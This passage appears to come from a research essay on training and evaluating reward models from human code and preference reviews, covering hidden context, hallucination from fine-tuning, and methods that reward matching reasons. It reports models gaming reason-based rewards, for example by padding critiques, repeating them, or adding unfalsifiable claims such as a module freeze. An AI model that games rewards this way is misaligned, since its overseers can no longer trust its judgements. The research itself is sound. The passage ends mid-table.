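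Errors of this kind can build up over a longer sequence. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot machines, the best of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert usually played the best one. An imitator that treated its own past choices as evidence mostly played a wrong machine in two of the three runs the researchers show. A corrected imitator moved towards the best machine in all three of its runs.

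The problem shrinks when the visible material almost reveals the hidden fact, which Ortega and colleagues think is true in many domains. Otherwise, correcting it requires an expert to look at the model's own output at each step and show what they would have done next. Recorded demonstrations, such as a store of old code reviews, cannot provide this because they show only how the expert continued from their own choices.

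### Fine-tuning on facts a model does not know

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tests a related worry, that training a model to state facts it has no basis for makes it less reliable in general. In the experiments, Google's PaLM 2-S answered short factual questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", from memory.

The researchers first estimated which answers the model already knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of four worked examples, and collected its most probable answer and 16 random samples for each set. If all 170 answers were wrong, they classified the fact as unknown. They then built training sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts. They trained some models until accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and others for 50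 passes, by which time those models had learned every training answer.

Models learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and their accuracy on new questions fell as they did so. A simple formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the number of known facts the model has learned divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same ratio for unknown facts. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at its peak and 25.8% after 50 passes. Its accuracy on the questions that the original model had answered most reliably dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%. The harm also spread to kinds of question absent from the training set, but was less than half as large there. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm.

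Later experiments have found similar effects in longer texts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists controlled studies of long-form answers and of individual claims within training examples. Perhaps the most relevant result for reward models comes from Kang and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). When a fine-tuned model faces a question it cannot answer, its response imitates the training answers for facts it did not know. By analogy, a reward model that cannot judge a code change might produce the kind of explanation reviewers gave when they relied on private knowledge.

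The cause is less certain. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model learns a general habit of giving answers that have no basis in its existing knowledge. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes much of the damage to interference between similar facts. After learning that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. This did not happen when the new place's name was a meaningless code. If interference is the main cause, training on freezes may do little harm to a reward model's claims about null checks.

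A freeze also differs from the facts in these experiments because it varies between changes that look alike, whereas a town's location stays the same, which lets a model memorise it. The experiments therefore suggest that training on hidden facts might damage other judgements too, but the 19% follows from the missing information alone.

### Whether stated reasons are the real reasons

Training on written reasons also assumes that reviewers know why they reached their verdicts. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often cannot observe the causes of their judgements and offer a plausible explanation instead. In one experiment they reviewed, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. Nobody gave the pair's position as a reason, and almost everybody denied that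 it had any effect.

An experiment found a similar weakness in the people who label training data. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 annotators compared pairs of AI-written texts. In 200 trials, the researchers swapped the annotator's choice for the rejected text and asked for a justification. The annotators failed to report 91% of the swaps, though some may have noticed without objecting, and some gave reasons that fitted their original choice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators may judge a response with both strengths and weaknesses by whichever aspect happens to stand out.

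These annotators were judging unfamiliar texts, whereas a maintainer who rejects a change because of an agreed freeze probably knows that this was the reason. But a maintainer who distrusts a contributor whose last change broke the build might write only that the function names are inconsistent. A reward model trained on that explanation would learn to penalize the names. The policy would then fix them, and the maintainer would still reject the change.

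A model's stated reasons may not explain its verdicts. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* measured how often a model justified its verdict by praising one response without comparing it to the other. Training on verdicts alone raised the rate from 17.8% to 62.0%, which suggests that the model often picked a winner first and justified it afterwards. When the researchers instead rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

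A reason can be true and useful even if it did not cause the verdict. The null check is missing whether or not its absence influenced the reviewer. The rationales that helped Zhang and colleagues' verifier did not record any reviewer's thinking. Mistaken self-reports matter most when the reward model has to learn how much weight to give each reason.

### Editing the reviews before training

Developers can edit reviews to remove claims that the verifier cannot check. Deleting only the sentence about the freeze would leave the rejection without its decisive reason, and the reward model might learn that a missing test is enough to reject a change.

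Deleting the whole review avoids this. Among the remaining 73% of reviews, the rejection rate is 0.14/0.73, or 19%, close to the 20% rate without a freeze. The reward model then approximately predicts whether the reviewer would accept the change if the module were not frozen. That may be a better target for teaching a policy to write good code, although the model will be badly wrong about frozen modules. Deletion also requires reviewers to mention the freeze consistently. If they cited it in only half of the rejections it caused, the rejection rate among the remaining reviews would be 32%.

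*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* describes a similar filter. GPT-5 split human reviews into separate points, kept the ones that cited concrete evidence and removed generic opinions. But this filter might well keep "the team froze this module on Tuesday", because the statement is concrete. Developers would instead need to check whether the verifier can settle each point from the material it has.

Another option is to give the reward model the missing facts, such as a record of the freeze, so that it can cite them accurately. The record must also be available whenever the reward model scores a change after training, because otherwise it might treat a missing record as proof that there is no freeze.

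Where no record exists, developers can replace the claim with a statement that the fact is unknown. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a training set in which half the facts were unknown, changing the answers for that half to "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it was trained to answer every question. Training it for longer also stopped reducing its accuracy on the questions it answered. However, its correct answers fell from 43.0% to about 36% of all the questions, so it also declined some that it would otherwise have got right.

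In code reviews, developers would have to add this statement to every look-alike review, including the acceptances. If they replaced only the sentences that cite a freeze, the imitator would call the freeze unknown in a random 27% of cases and ignore it in the rest. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends letting annotators answer "unsure" or "cannot judge" without penalty, but a reviewer who knows about the freeze has no reason to give either answer, so someone who sees only the change and the tests would have to decide what is unknown.

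## Rewarding the right verdict for the right reasons

Developers can use written reviews without training the reward model to copy them. The model writes its own reasons, and training rewards it when its verdict is right and its reasons agree with the reviewer's. Several studies from 2026 support this approach, mostly by showing that a model's reasons get worse when training rewards only the verdict.

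*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. It used HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which experts compare two responses and explain their choice. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the response that the experts preferred, its critique missed their main arguments 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small reward model trained on verdicts. But on maths problems, models very rarely reached the right answer through an invalid solution, since a correct number is hard to reach by luck.

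### Matching reasons one by one

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, by researchers at Alibaba's Qwen team and two universities, turns the comparison of reasons into a training reward. GPT-5 first split the experts' explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate points, usually about four per comparison. The model under test then lists its own reasons in order of importance, and another language model, called MetaJudge, pairs the two lists. MetaJudge gives each pairing a score from 0 to 1. Each reason can appear in only one pairing, so a single broad complaint cannot match several specific ones. The researchers define rationale consistency as the average, over all comparisons, of

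total score of the best pairing / number of points the experts made

One comparison concerns a request for advertisements for a product called Tips. The user wanted them to mention playing a game in advance to relieve stress, and set a "count limit" of 100. The experts preferred the second set of ads and made four points:

- the first set never names the product;
- it uses hashtags, which do not suit advertisements;
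- some of its ads exceed 100 characters;
- the second set leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the second set. o3 matched three of the four points by counting the characters and identifying the missing name and the missing idea. o3-mini matched none of the points and instead cited the second set's emoji, clear labels and "Under 100 Characters" heading. A policy could get the same credit for that heading by putting it above ads of any length.

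Nineteen models were compared in this way. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3 on HelpSteer3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the experts' points. The measure seems fairly stable. Replacing MetaJudge's language model with a stronger one barely changed the scores (R² = 0.98), and models ranked similarly on a creative-writing dataset that other people had annotated.

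For training, the order of the reasons also counts. The reward is

R = V × (1/H) × Σ P(k) m(k)

V is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and H is the number of points the experts made. m(k) is 1 if the model's k-th reason matches one of those points and 0 otherwise, and P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that match. The part after V is called average precision, a measure from research on search engines. Suppose the experts made four points and the model lists five reasons, of which the first, second and fifth match. The average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/5)/4 = 0.65. If the third, fourth and fifth match instead, it is 0.36.

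The formula multiplies the two parts, so a model earns nothing for a right verdict without matching reasons or for good reasons with a wrong verdict. The verdict has to count because a model rewarded only for its reasons gave verdicts that contradicted them, as the previous section mentioned.

### What changed when reasons counted

The researchers trained otherwise identical models with the full reward and with V alone.

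| | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing it to the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Training on verdicts alone made the model's reasons worse than before training. Vague reasons, such as that the code "has a logical error" or that one response was more detailed, replaced reasons that cited specific evidence. Both models earned almost the same reward for their verdicts throughout training, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the decline.

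The large gain on HelpSteer3 is partly expected, because training rewarded nearly the same quantity that the test measured. On creative writing, which was absent from the training data, the full reward improved consistency by only 1.4 points over the starting model. Most of its advantage there came from avoiding the decline.

Benchmarks that score only the verdict provide more independent evidence. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, the full reward raised accuracy from 70.0% to 79.1% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a 30-billion-parameter model. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model notices subtle errors despite differences in style, the gains were 3.1 and 2.2 points. A rival model that judges responses by stated principles came within a point of the larger model's average over both benchmarks, so other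 methods can reach about the same level.

The researchers then used the 30-billion-parameter reward models to train policies. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of demanding user requests, scores rose from 41.1% to 62.0% with the verdict-only reward model and to 69.1% with the other. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The researchers suggest that scores improved more on creative requests because these often contain requirements, such as word limits, that a careless judge overlooks.

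### Two reward models with the same accuracy

*R-Align*, from the AI company StepFun and two Chinese universities, begins by comparing two existing models. Qwen3-14B, a general language model, and RRM-32B, a specialised generative reward model, agreed with people's preferences almost equally often on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, for example). The researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got worse on tests of maths, code and general ability, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving.

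The researchers attribute the difference to spurious correctness, which occurs when a reward model gives the right verdict for reasons that do not match a reference explanation. In their illustration, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers the more sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. They define the rate of spurious correctness as a share of right verdicts, and combine it with accuracy in a fidelity score:

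spurious correctness = right verdicts with mismatched reasons / all right verdicts

fidelity = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

The fidelity score is therefore the share of all comparisons in which both the verdict and the reasons are right. On HelpSteer3, spurious correctness was 40.0% for Qwen3-14B and 59.0% for RRM-32B, which gives fidelity scores of 44.5% and 30.6%. The two models differ much more in fidelity than in accuracy.

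The training method, also called R-Align, gives a reward of 1 when both the verdict and the reasons are right, and 0 otherwise. The table compares it with training on verdicts alone. The first three columns show results on HelpSteer3. The last shows the average score across eight benchmarks for a policy trained with each reward model. Before that training, the policy averaged 53.9.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity | Policy's average |
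|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdict only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

With both reward model sizes, R-Align produced a policy about two points better than verdict-only training did. Most of the policies lost some ability in maths and science, but the R-Align ones usually lost less. On a 2025 maths competition, for instance, the policy's score fell from 67.6% to 58.3% with the smaller verdict-only reward model and to 64.2% with the smaller R-Align one. However, the smaller R-Align model's policy did worse than the corresponding verdict-only policy on tests of instruction-following and long conversations.

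Verdict-only training increased spurious correctness in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark tested. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3, where spurious correctness fell by about one point. The larger verdict-only model's results are also hard to reconcile with the theory, because its fidelity fell by more than four points, yet the policy trained with it was slightly better.

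### How much weight the correlations can bear

The study's most quoted result is that fidelity on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.947 with the policy's later performance, while accuracy correlated at only 0.366. The other two benchmarks showed a similar contrast. If this held in general, developers could use fidelity, but not accuracy, to choose a reward model before paying to train a policy.

The correlations come from seven reward models, the six in the table and RRM-32B. With so few models, the standard 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 0.68 to 0.99 for fidelity and −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy. These intervals are still too narrow, because they assume the models are independent and six of the seven are versions of Qwen3.

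RRM-32B also accounts for most of the contrast between accuracy and fidelity. Without it, the published figures for the other six reward models give correlations of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity on HelpSteer3. On the other two benchmarks, the correlation for accuracy rises from 0.38 and 0.22 to about 0.66 and 0.65. Fidelity still has the higher correlation on all three, but the claim that accuracy predicts almost nothing depends on RRM-32B alone. That model differs from the others in size and training as well as in the quality of its reasons, and any of these differences could have contributed to its policy's decline.

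### Where the reference reasons came from

A score for giving the right reasons also depends on who decided which reasons are right. HelpSteer3 includes explanations from human experts, and Gemini 3 Pro merged these into one reference for each comparison. The other two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, record only which response was better. For these, and for training data without human explanations, *R-Align* told Gemini which response had won and asked it to explain why.

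The instructions for this step require Gemini to support the given verdict. If it finds no important difference between the responses, it must explain how minor factors such as tone or formatting justify the choice. The study criticises reward models for this same habit of explaining a decision that was made on other grounds. If people preferred the bulleted reply for its bullets, a model that praised its sympathy might match the reference and still be wrong about their reasons. Gemini would also write a plausible defence of a label that was wrong.

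Gemini 3 Pro then judged, for all three benchmarks, whether each model's reasons matched the references it had written. Its own rate of spurious correctness was the lowest, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3 and under 2% on the other two. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode had 11.7% on HelpSteer3, and 3.4% and 6.9% on the others. Gemini had an obvious advantage because it both wrote the references and graded the answers, though it may also be good at this task.

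To check Gemini's marking, the researchers had people mark 53 of the same cases from HelpSteer3, and Gemini agreed with them closely (F1 = 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Qwen3-14B had reached the right verdict in all 53, and the references in that dataset draw on human reviews. The check therefore supports Gemini's ability to compare two explanations, but provides no evidence that the explanations Gemini wrote from a label alone are right, or that Gemini is impartial towards itself.

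GPT-OSS-120B, a cheaper model, did the marking during training. R-Align's reward models therefore learned from one strong model's explanations and another's judgements, while the verdict-only models received only the labels. Some of the gain may come from this extra teaching, and a fairer comparison would give the verdict-only models help of similar value.

### When several reasons are valid

A verdict can have more than one good explanation. A reviewer may reject a code change for its missing null check, while the reward model rejects it for a missing test that the reviewer also objected to but did not mention. Grading the model on whether its reason matches the reviewer's would count its reason as a failure, although it is true and useful.

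*R-Align* concedes that strict matching could in theory penalise sound reasoning, but argues that this is less of a problem in practice, citing the very low spurious correctness of strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If many different explanations were equally good, the paper argues, capable models would choose different ones and often miss the reference. Since they mostly agree with it, the paper concludes that the logic behind good preference data must be fairly objective.

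The reply is partly convincing, particularly for HelpSteer3, where the references began with human experts. But DeepSeek-V3.2 was about as accurate as GPT-5 there, and 25% to 30% of its right verdicts still failed the test. Strong models may also agree because they explain verdicts in similar ways, especially when one of them wrote the references.

The reply also seems to conflict with *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, which found that the best models matched only about 40% of experts' points on the same dataset. But the two studies set different standards. R-Align's judge accepts any explanation that contains the decisive reason, while MetaJudge gives credit for each separate point and allows each model only five reasons. Strong models may therefore often find the main reason and miss many of the smaller ones. A developer who trains on full lists would then be rewarding agreement on the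 details, which experts probably differ on more. The Qwen researchers removed generic remarks and statements that contradicted each other before comparing the lists, so the lists are cleaner than the original reviews.

### Smaller gains in other hands

Wang and colleagues developed a similar method, RM-NLHF, at about the same time. A wrong verdict gets a reward of 0 and a right one gets 1, plus a bonus if the model's main arguments are close enough to the human critique. Unlike the two methods above, RM-NLHF still rewards a right verdict with bad reasons, though less than one with good reasons.

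Their experience shows that a reward for reasons can itself be hacked. They first based the bonus on how many of the human arguments the model covered, and the model learned to write too many critiques, which made it more likely that some would match. They then switched to F1, which also penalises arguments that match nothing. After longer training, the model began to repeat the same critique, and they had to instruct the judge to check for repetition.

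They also found that the model did worse when they gave the bonus on examples with human critiques and rewarded only the verdict on the rest than when they used verdict-only training throughout. To fix this, they trained a second model on the human critiques to predict the bonus for examples without one. They kept retraining it as the reward model changed, because a fixed version became less accurate over time.

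With a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the bonus for reasons lowered accuracy on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports average accuracy of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without, but the seven individual scores with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is closer to two points than three. Policies trained with the two reward models differed more. On average, four language-model judges preferred the RM-NLHF policy's answers in 52% of comparisons and the other policy's in 39%. The RM-NLHF policy's answers were shorter, so a bias toward longer answers does not explain the preference.

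Li and colleagues reran both methods with smaller changes to the underlying models and found little or no benefit. The Qwen team's method used a fifth of the examples and did no better than verdict-only training (see the table in the previous section). RM-NLHF used all the examples, so comparing it with verdict-only training is cleaner. It averaged 0.3 points higher than verdict-only training on Qwen3-4B and 0.2 points lower on Gemma3-12B. Policies trained with the Gemma reward models scored 19.2% on Arena Hard v2 after verdict-only training, 18.9% with the Qwen team's method and 19.7% with RM-NLHF.

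Li and colleagues tested these methods as competitors to their own, EnGRICH, so they had less reason to tune them carefully. But EnGRICH also rewards reasons that match a human's, and it beat verdict-only training by about three points on both models. It turns each human critique into a list of key points and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. When every sampled verdict is wrong, EnGRICH shows the model which points it missed and has it try again. Without the reward for matching points, the Gemma version's average fell from 70.3% to about 68%, and the share of its right verdicts that came with unreliable critiques rose from 17% to 26%.

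The experiments give good evidence that verdict-only training can damage a reward model's reasons, and that rewarding better reasons can prevent this. The benefit to verdicts or policies is much less certain, and gains range from zero to nine points depending on the method, model and benchmark.

### What the experts knew and the reward model did not

None of these studies tests the effect of hidden context. The reward models were given the conversation and the two responses, and the researchers did not compare cases where the experts had private information with cases where they had none. *R-Align*'s explanations could hardly contain private information, since Gemini wrote them from the material the reward model was given, plus the verdict, and was instructed not to consult outside sources. All four points about the Tips advertisements can also be checked by reading the request and the ads.

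However, the experts behind HelpSteer3 seem to have looked some things up. In one conversation in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a user claims that Margaret Thatcher hypnotised one of her ministers. One response suggests that the minister Geoffrey Howe may have described himself as "mesmerized" by her, and the experts object that no source supports this. The reward model cannot search for sources. It might have learned enough about Howe in training to produce the same objection, as GPT-5 did, but it could not have learned about a freeze that a team agreed last week.

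The same case supports the previous section's doubt about the Qwen team's filter. The filter is told to keep only specific points that the "evaluation content" directly supports, but its prompt uses that label for both the conversation and the experts' own comments. Here, the filtered list includes the objection about sources and cites the experts as support.

If the reference includes a claim that the reward model cannot check, the reward encourages the model to guess it. In the example of the code change with four objections, suppose the model correctly rejects the change and lists the null check and the missing test first. If the module is frozen, these two reasons earn an average precision of 2/4, and adding "the module is frozen" as a third raises it to 3/4. If the module is not frozen, the reviewer has only three objections, and the model earns 2/3 with or without the false claim, because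 average precision does not penalise unmatched reasons at the end of a list. The guess can raise the reward but never lower it, so training would favour adding it to every such rejection.

R-Align's reward would encourage the reward model to give the most common explanation. With the earlier figures, that means accepting every look-alike change and never inventing a freeze. But if freezes covered 60% of the changes instead of 30%, the reviewer would cite a freeze in 54% of cases and accept only 38% of the changes. The model would then earn the most reward by rejecting every change and citing a freeze, which would be false in 40% of cases. A model that merely imitated the reviews would make the false claim in about 22% of cases. To prevent this, developers would have to check each reason against the material given to the reward model, as well as against the review.

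## Turning a review into questions that evidence can settle

Developers can make that check before training starts. They turn each of the reviewer's reasons into a question, discard any question that can't be answered from the verifier's material, and combine the answers to the rest into a reward.

### From rules to rubrics

DeepMind tried an early version of this with Sparrow, a chatbot it described in 2022. The developers wrote 23 rules, such as not pretending to have a human identity, and asked people whether Sparrow had broken a particular rule in a conversation. They trained a reward model to predict the answers and used it alongside a model of people's overall preferences.

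OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards (2024) used an existing language model to do the checking. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, describes the method as checking whether a reply complies with specific safety policies, such as whether a refusal includes a brief apology. The study estimates that such systems rely on about ten fixed principles.

A fixed list cannot cover what matters in each separate task, so later projects wrote a rubric for every prompt. Rubrics as Rewards (2025) did this for tasks that no program can verify, with a separate language model as the judge. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, consider it the closest forerunner of their own checklists. HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health, and physicians wrote the criteria for each one. A criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points,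 and the negative ones describe things a response should not do. The score for a response is

score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

where wᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. A response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1. The same formula works for a code change:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
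|---|---|---|---|
| The test for the reported bug passes | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| The change keeps the existing null check | 3 | No | 0 |
| A test covers empty input | 2 | No | 0 |
| The change leaves debugging output in the code | −2 | Yes | −2 |

The positive weights add up to 10, so the score is (5 − 2)/10 = 0.3. If the policy restores the null check, the score rises to 0.6. A reviewer might reject both versions, and a reward based on the verdict would then be equally low for both.

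### What makes a question checkable

Fact-checkers have a similar problem when they split a long text into claims they can look up. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to do this. For each sentence, the model identifies any part that evidence could settle, rewrites it to make sense alone, notes relationships such as cause or timing, and splits the result into small claims. It can also label a sentence as containing no verifiable claim or as unable to stand alone. A separate verifier then compares each claim with passages from Wikipedia or a web search.

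During training, another language model marks every claim against a checklist of five criteria:

- it makes one complete statement that evidence can settle;
- it is relevant enough to the original question for a search to find useful evidence;
- it includes all the qualifiers it needs;
- it names the things and relationships it refers to;
- it adds nothing that the source did not contain.

Each criterion has a weight, and a claim's score is the weighted average of its marks. The reward for the whole set is the geometric mean of the claims' scores, so one bad claim lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. For example, scores of 1 and 0.2 have a geometric mean of 0.45 and an ordinary average of 0.6. This checklist reward has the same weight as a reward for correct formatting and a reward for helping the verifier reach the right conclusion.

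These criteria rule out many sentences from ordinary code reviews. "It removes the check and has no tests" makes two claims, so a "no" would not show which one is false. "This breaks on empty input" does not specify what breaks. "The function is slow" omits the input size, and a function may be slow on a million records but fast on a hundred. Dash and colleagues consider a prompt that asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". They give "Does the response avoid the word 'travel'?" as a good question and "Is the response engaging?" as a bad one, because the prompt never asked for an engaging response.

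The claim "the team froze this module on Tuesday" could satisfy all five criteria. It makes one specific statement, and a search of the team's messages could settle it. The checklist was designed for a verifier that can search for evidence, but the reward model in the running example has only the change and the tests. Developers who borrow the checklist therefore need to add a sixth criterion, that the supplied material alone is enough to answer the question.

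The size of the claims also matters. On four sets of sentences and short passages, the trained model's claims led to an average macro-F1 of 76.0, up from 71.6 before training. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims. An older method that split each passage into about 14 claims, instead of about three, averaged 67.7. Magomere and colleagues also report results on two sets of whole responses, but at least one macro-F1 score there is higher than the accompanying recall figures allow, so the results on the four sets of shorter texts are safer to rely on.

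Claims can also be too broad. A rival method, which averaged fewer than two claims per text, caught only 8% of the unsupported responses in one set of whole responses, while the new method caught 50%. A response with one false sentence among many true ones can look well supported unless that sentence is checked separately. When the researchers rewarded their model for formatting and the verifier's accuracy but not for the checklist, it began producing fewer and broader claims.

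### The four objections as questions

The table rewrites the four objections from the running example to meet these criteria.

| The reviewer's reason | Question for the verifier | Can the change and the tests answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| The change removes a null check | Does the change delete a check for missing data without adding an equivalent one in the same function? | Yes |
| No test covers empty input | Does any supplied test call the changed function with empty input? | Yes |
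| The change will break a billing job | Does the billing job still finish correctly after this change? | No, unless a supplied test runs the job |
| The team agreed to freeze the module | Was the module frozen when the policy submitted the change? | No |

Two questions remain. The billing question could also be kept in a weaker form, such as "Does the change rename a function that code outside this file could call?" The deleted and added lines are enough to answer that, but a "yes" does not prove that the billing job will break. If the developer gives this question the weight that the reviewer gave to a broken billing job, the policy will learn to avoid harmless renames.

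No other question can usefully replace the one about the freeze. Without it, the reward model stops making up freezes, but it also stops predicting the reviewer's verdict. The policy learns to keep null checks and write tests but learns nothing about respecting a freeze.

Hidden context can still return through the weights. A developer might avoid choosing points by hand and instead fit the weights to past verdicts. Suppose that without a freeze the reviewer rejects 60% of changes that delete a null check and 10% of those that keep it, a difference of 50 percentage points. Suppose also that a freeze is in force 30% of the time and leads to rejection in 90% of cases either way. The observed rejection rates are then

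0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69 with the check deleted

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34 with the check kept

The difference shrinks to 35 points. This does little harm if freezes are unrelated to the answers, because every other difference shrinks by the same 30% and the questions keep their relative importance. But in the earlier example, freezes were more common when people wrote one-line descriptions, and the rejection rate was 62% for short descriptions and 34% for longer ones. "Is the description longer than one line?" is checkable, and fitted weights would give it 28 points, almost as many as the null check, although the reviewer never cared about it. Weights need the same scrutiny as questions, and it would be safer to fit them only to reviews unaffected by a freeze.

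### Learning which questions to ask

Writing good questions by hand for thousands of tasks takes a lot of work. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) trains a language model to write them for fact-checking. The model receives a claim and a document, writes a question, answers it from the document, and repeats this until it labels the claim supported or refuted.

The result's score is the sum of seven rewards. Four fairly simple ones cover the format, the final verdict, the number of questions, and how much the questions repeat one another. A fifth measures coverage by testing whether a language-model judge can reach the correct verdict from the answers without seeing the document. If it cannot, the questions probably missed something important.

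The sixth reward measures whether each question was necessary. The researchers first had a judge score each question's relevance, but almost every question scored about 0.9, including those only loosely related to the claim. They then tried removing one question and its answer at a time to see how the judge's verdict changed.

| Verdict with all the answers | Verdict without this answer | Score | Label |
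|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1 | Necessary |
| Right | Right | ½ | Redundant |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | Neutral |
| Wrong | Right | −1 | Harmful |

The reward for the whole set is the lowest score of any question in it, so a set with a harmful question earns −1 no matter how many neutral questions the policy adds. If the reward were the average, two neutral questions and a harmful one would earn −⅓, and the policy could shrink the penalty further by adding more neutral questions.

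This test works less well for code reviews. If a change lacks both a null check and a test, and either fault is enough to reject it, removing just one of the two questions leaves the verdict unchanged. Both questions then count as redundant, although both faults are real.

Hidden context causes a worse error. Suppose the reviewer rejects a change because of a freeze that the judge doesn't know about. The null check is intact but a test is missing. The judge accepts the change because the missing test is its only fault, and this contradicts the label. Without the answer about the null check, the judge sees only the missing test and rejects the change, which matches the label. The null-check question therefore scores −1, even though it was relevant and answered correctly. The method suits fact-checking data better than raw review verdicts, because a fact-checking label is supposed to follow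 from the document.

The seventh reward could help to exclude questions about hidden context. For each question, it multiplies three scores:

answerable × atomic × correct

The first score is 1 if the question can be answered from the document alone and 0 otherwise. The second is the share of five checks that the question passes, such as having a single focus and naming specific things from the claim. The third depends on whether the answer contradicts the document or adds outside information. A question about the freeze might pass all the checks on its wording, but it can't be answered from the change and the tests, so the product is zero. If the scores were added instead of multiplied, good wording could partly make up for the missing evidence.

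A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 5,000 claims reached a balanced accuracy of 86.3% on benchmarks similar to its training data and 69.8% on others. Roy Dipta and colleagues report that it matched models about four times its size. The model was trained with all seven rewards on a carefully filtered dataset, so we cannot tell from these results how much the necessity test contributed.

### Extracting principles from human reviews

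Reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback (RLBFF) starts with reviews that people have already written. The NVIDIA researchers took theirs from HelpSteer3, which has 40,821 prompts with two responses each and up to three written reviews of each response. They used DeepSeek-V3 to list the principles each reviewer applied, such as "accuracy of information" or "code readability". For each principle, the model quoted the supporting words from the review and recorded "yes", "no" or "partially" for whether the response satisfied it.

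This produced about 1.2 million principles, which the researchers filtered in several ways:

- They removed the 2.2% of principles whose quotations did not resemble anything in the review. Earlier attempts without quotations had often led the model to invent principles.
- They removed "helpfulness", because it describes overall quality.
- They removed the 13.8% marked "partially", because reviewers may mean very different things by it.
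- They kept a principle only if each of the other reviewers of the same response had mentioned something similar, as measured by a model that compares meanings.

The last filter was by far the strictest. It left about 100,000 principles, or 33,000 after the researchers merged similar ones from different reviewers. They accepted losing many good principles in return for cleaner data. Accuracy on JudgeBench was 76.3% with the threshold they chose, 72.3% with a looser one that kept 95,000 examples, and 73.7% with a tighter one that kept 11,000. Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted principles and answers against the original reviews, and the majority agreed with 88.9% of them.

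None of these filters tests whether the material the reward model sees can settle the question. Requiring agreement would probably remove a fact that only one reviewer knew, but a freeze that the whole team knew about could pass every filter. The principles are also much broader than the questions in the previous tables. More than half are a single word, such as "clarity", and "accuracy" covers every factual statement in a response. RLBFF therefore falls between an overall verdict and a set of narrow questions.

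The researchers trained two kinds of reward model on this data. The faster one, based on Llama 3.3 70B, reads a prompt, a response and a principle, and predicts "Yes" or "No". Its reward is

log P(Yes) − log P(No)

which is 0 when the two answers are equally likely, about 2.2 when "Yes" has a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 at 99%. The other model, based on Qwen3-32B, writes out its reasoning before answering and takes over a hundred times as long.

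The table compares them with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses. PrincipleBench, a benchmark the researchers built, contains 487 comparisons that people labelled for qualities such as clarity and lack of repetition.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5% | 68.9% | 89.5% |
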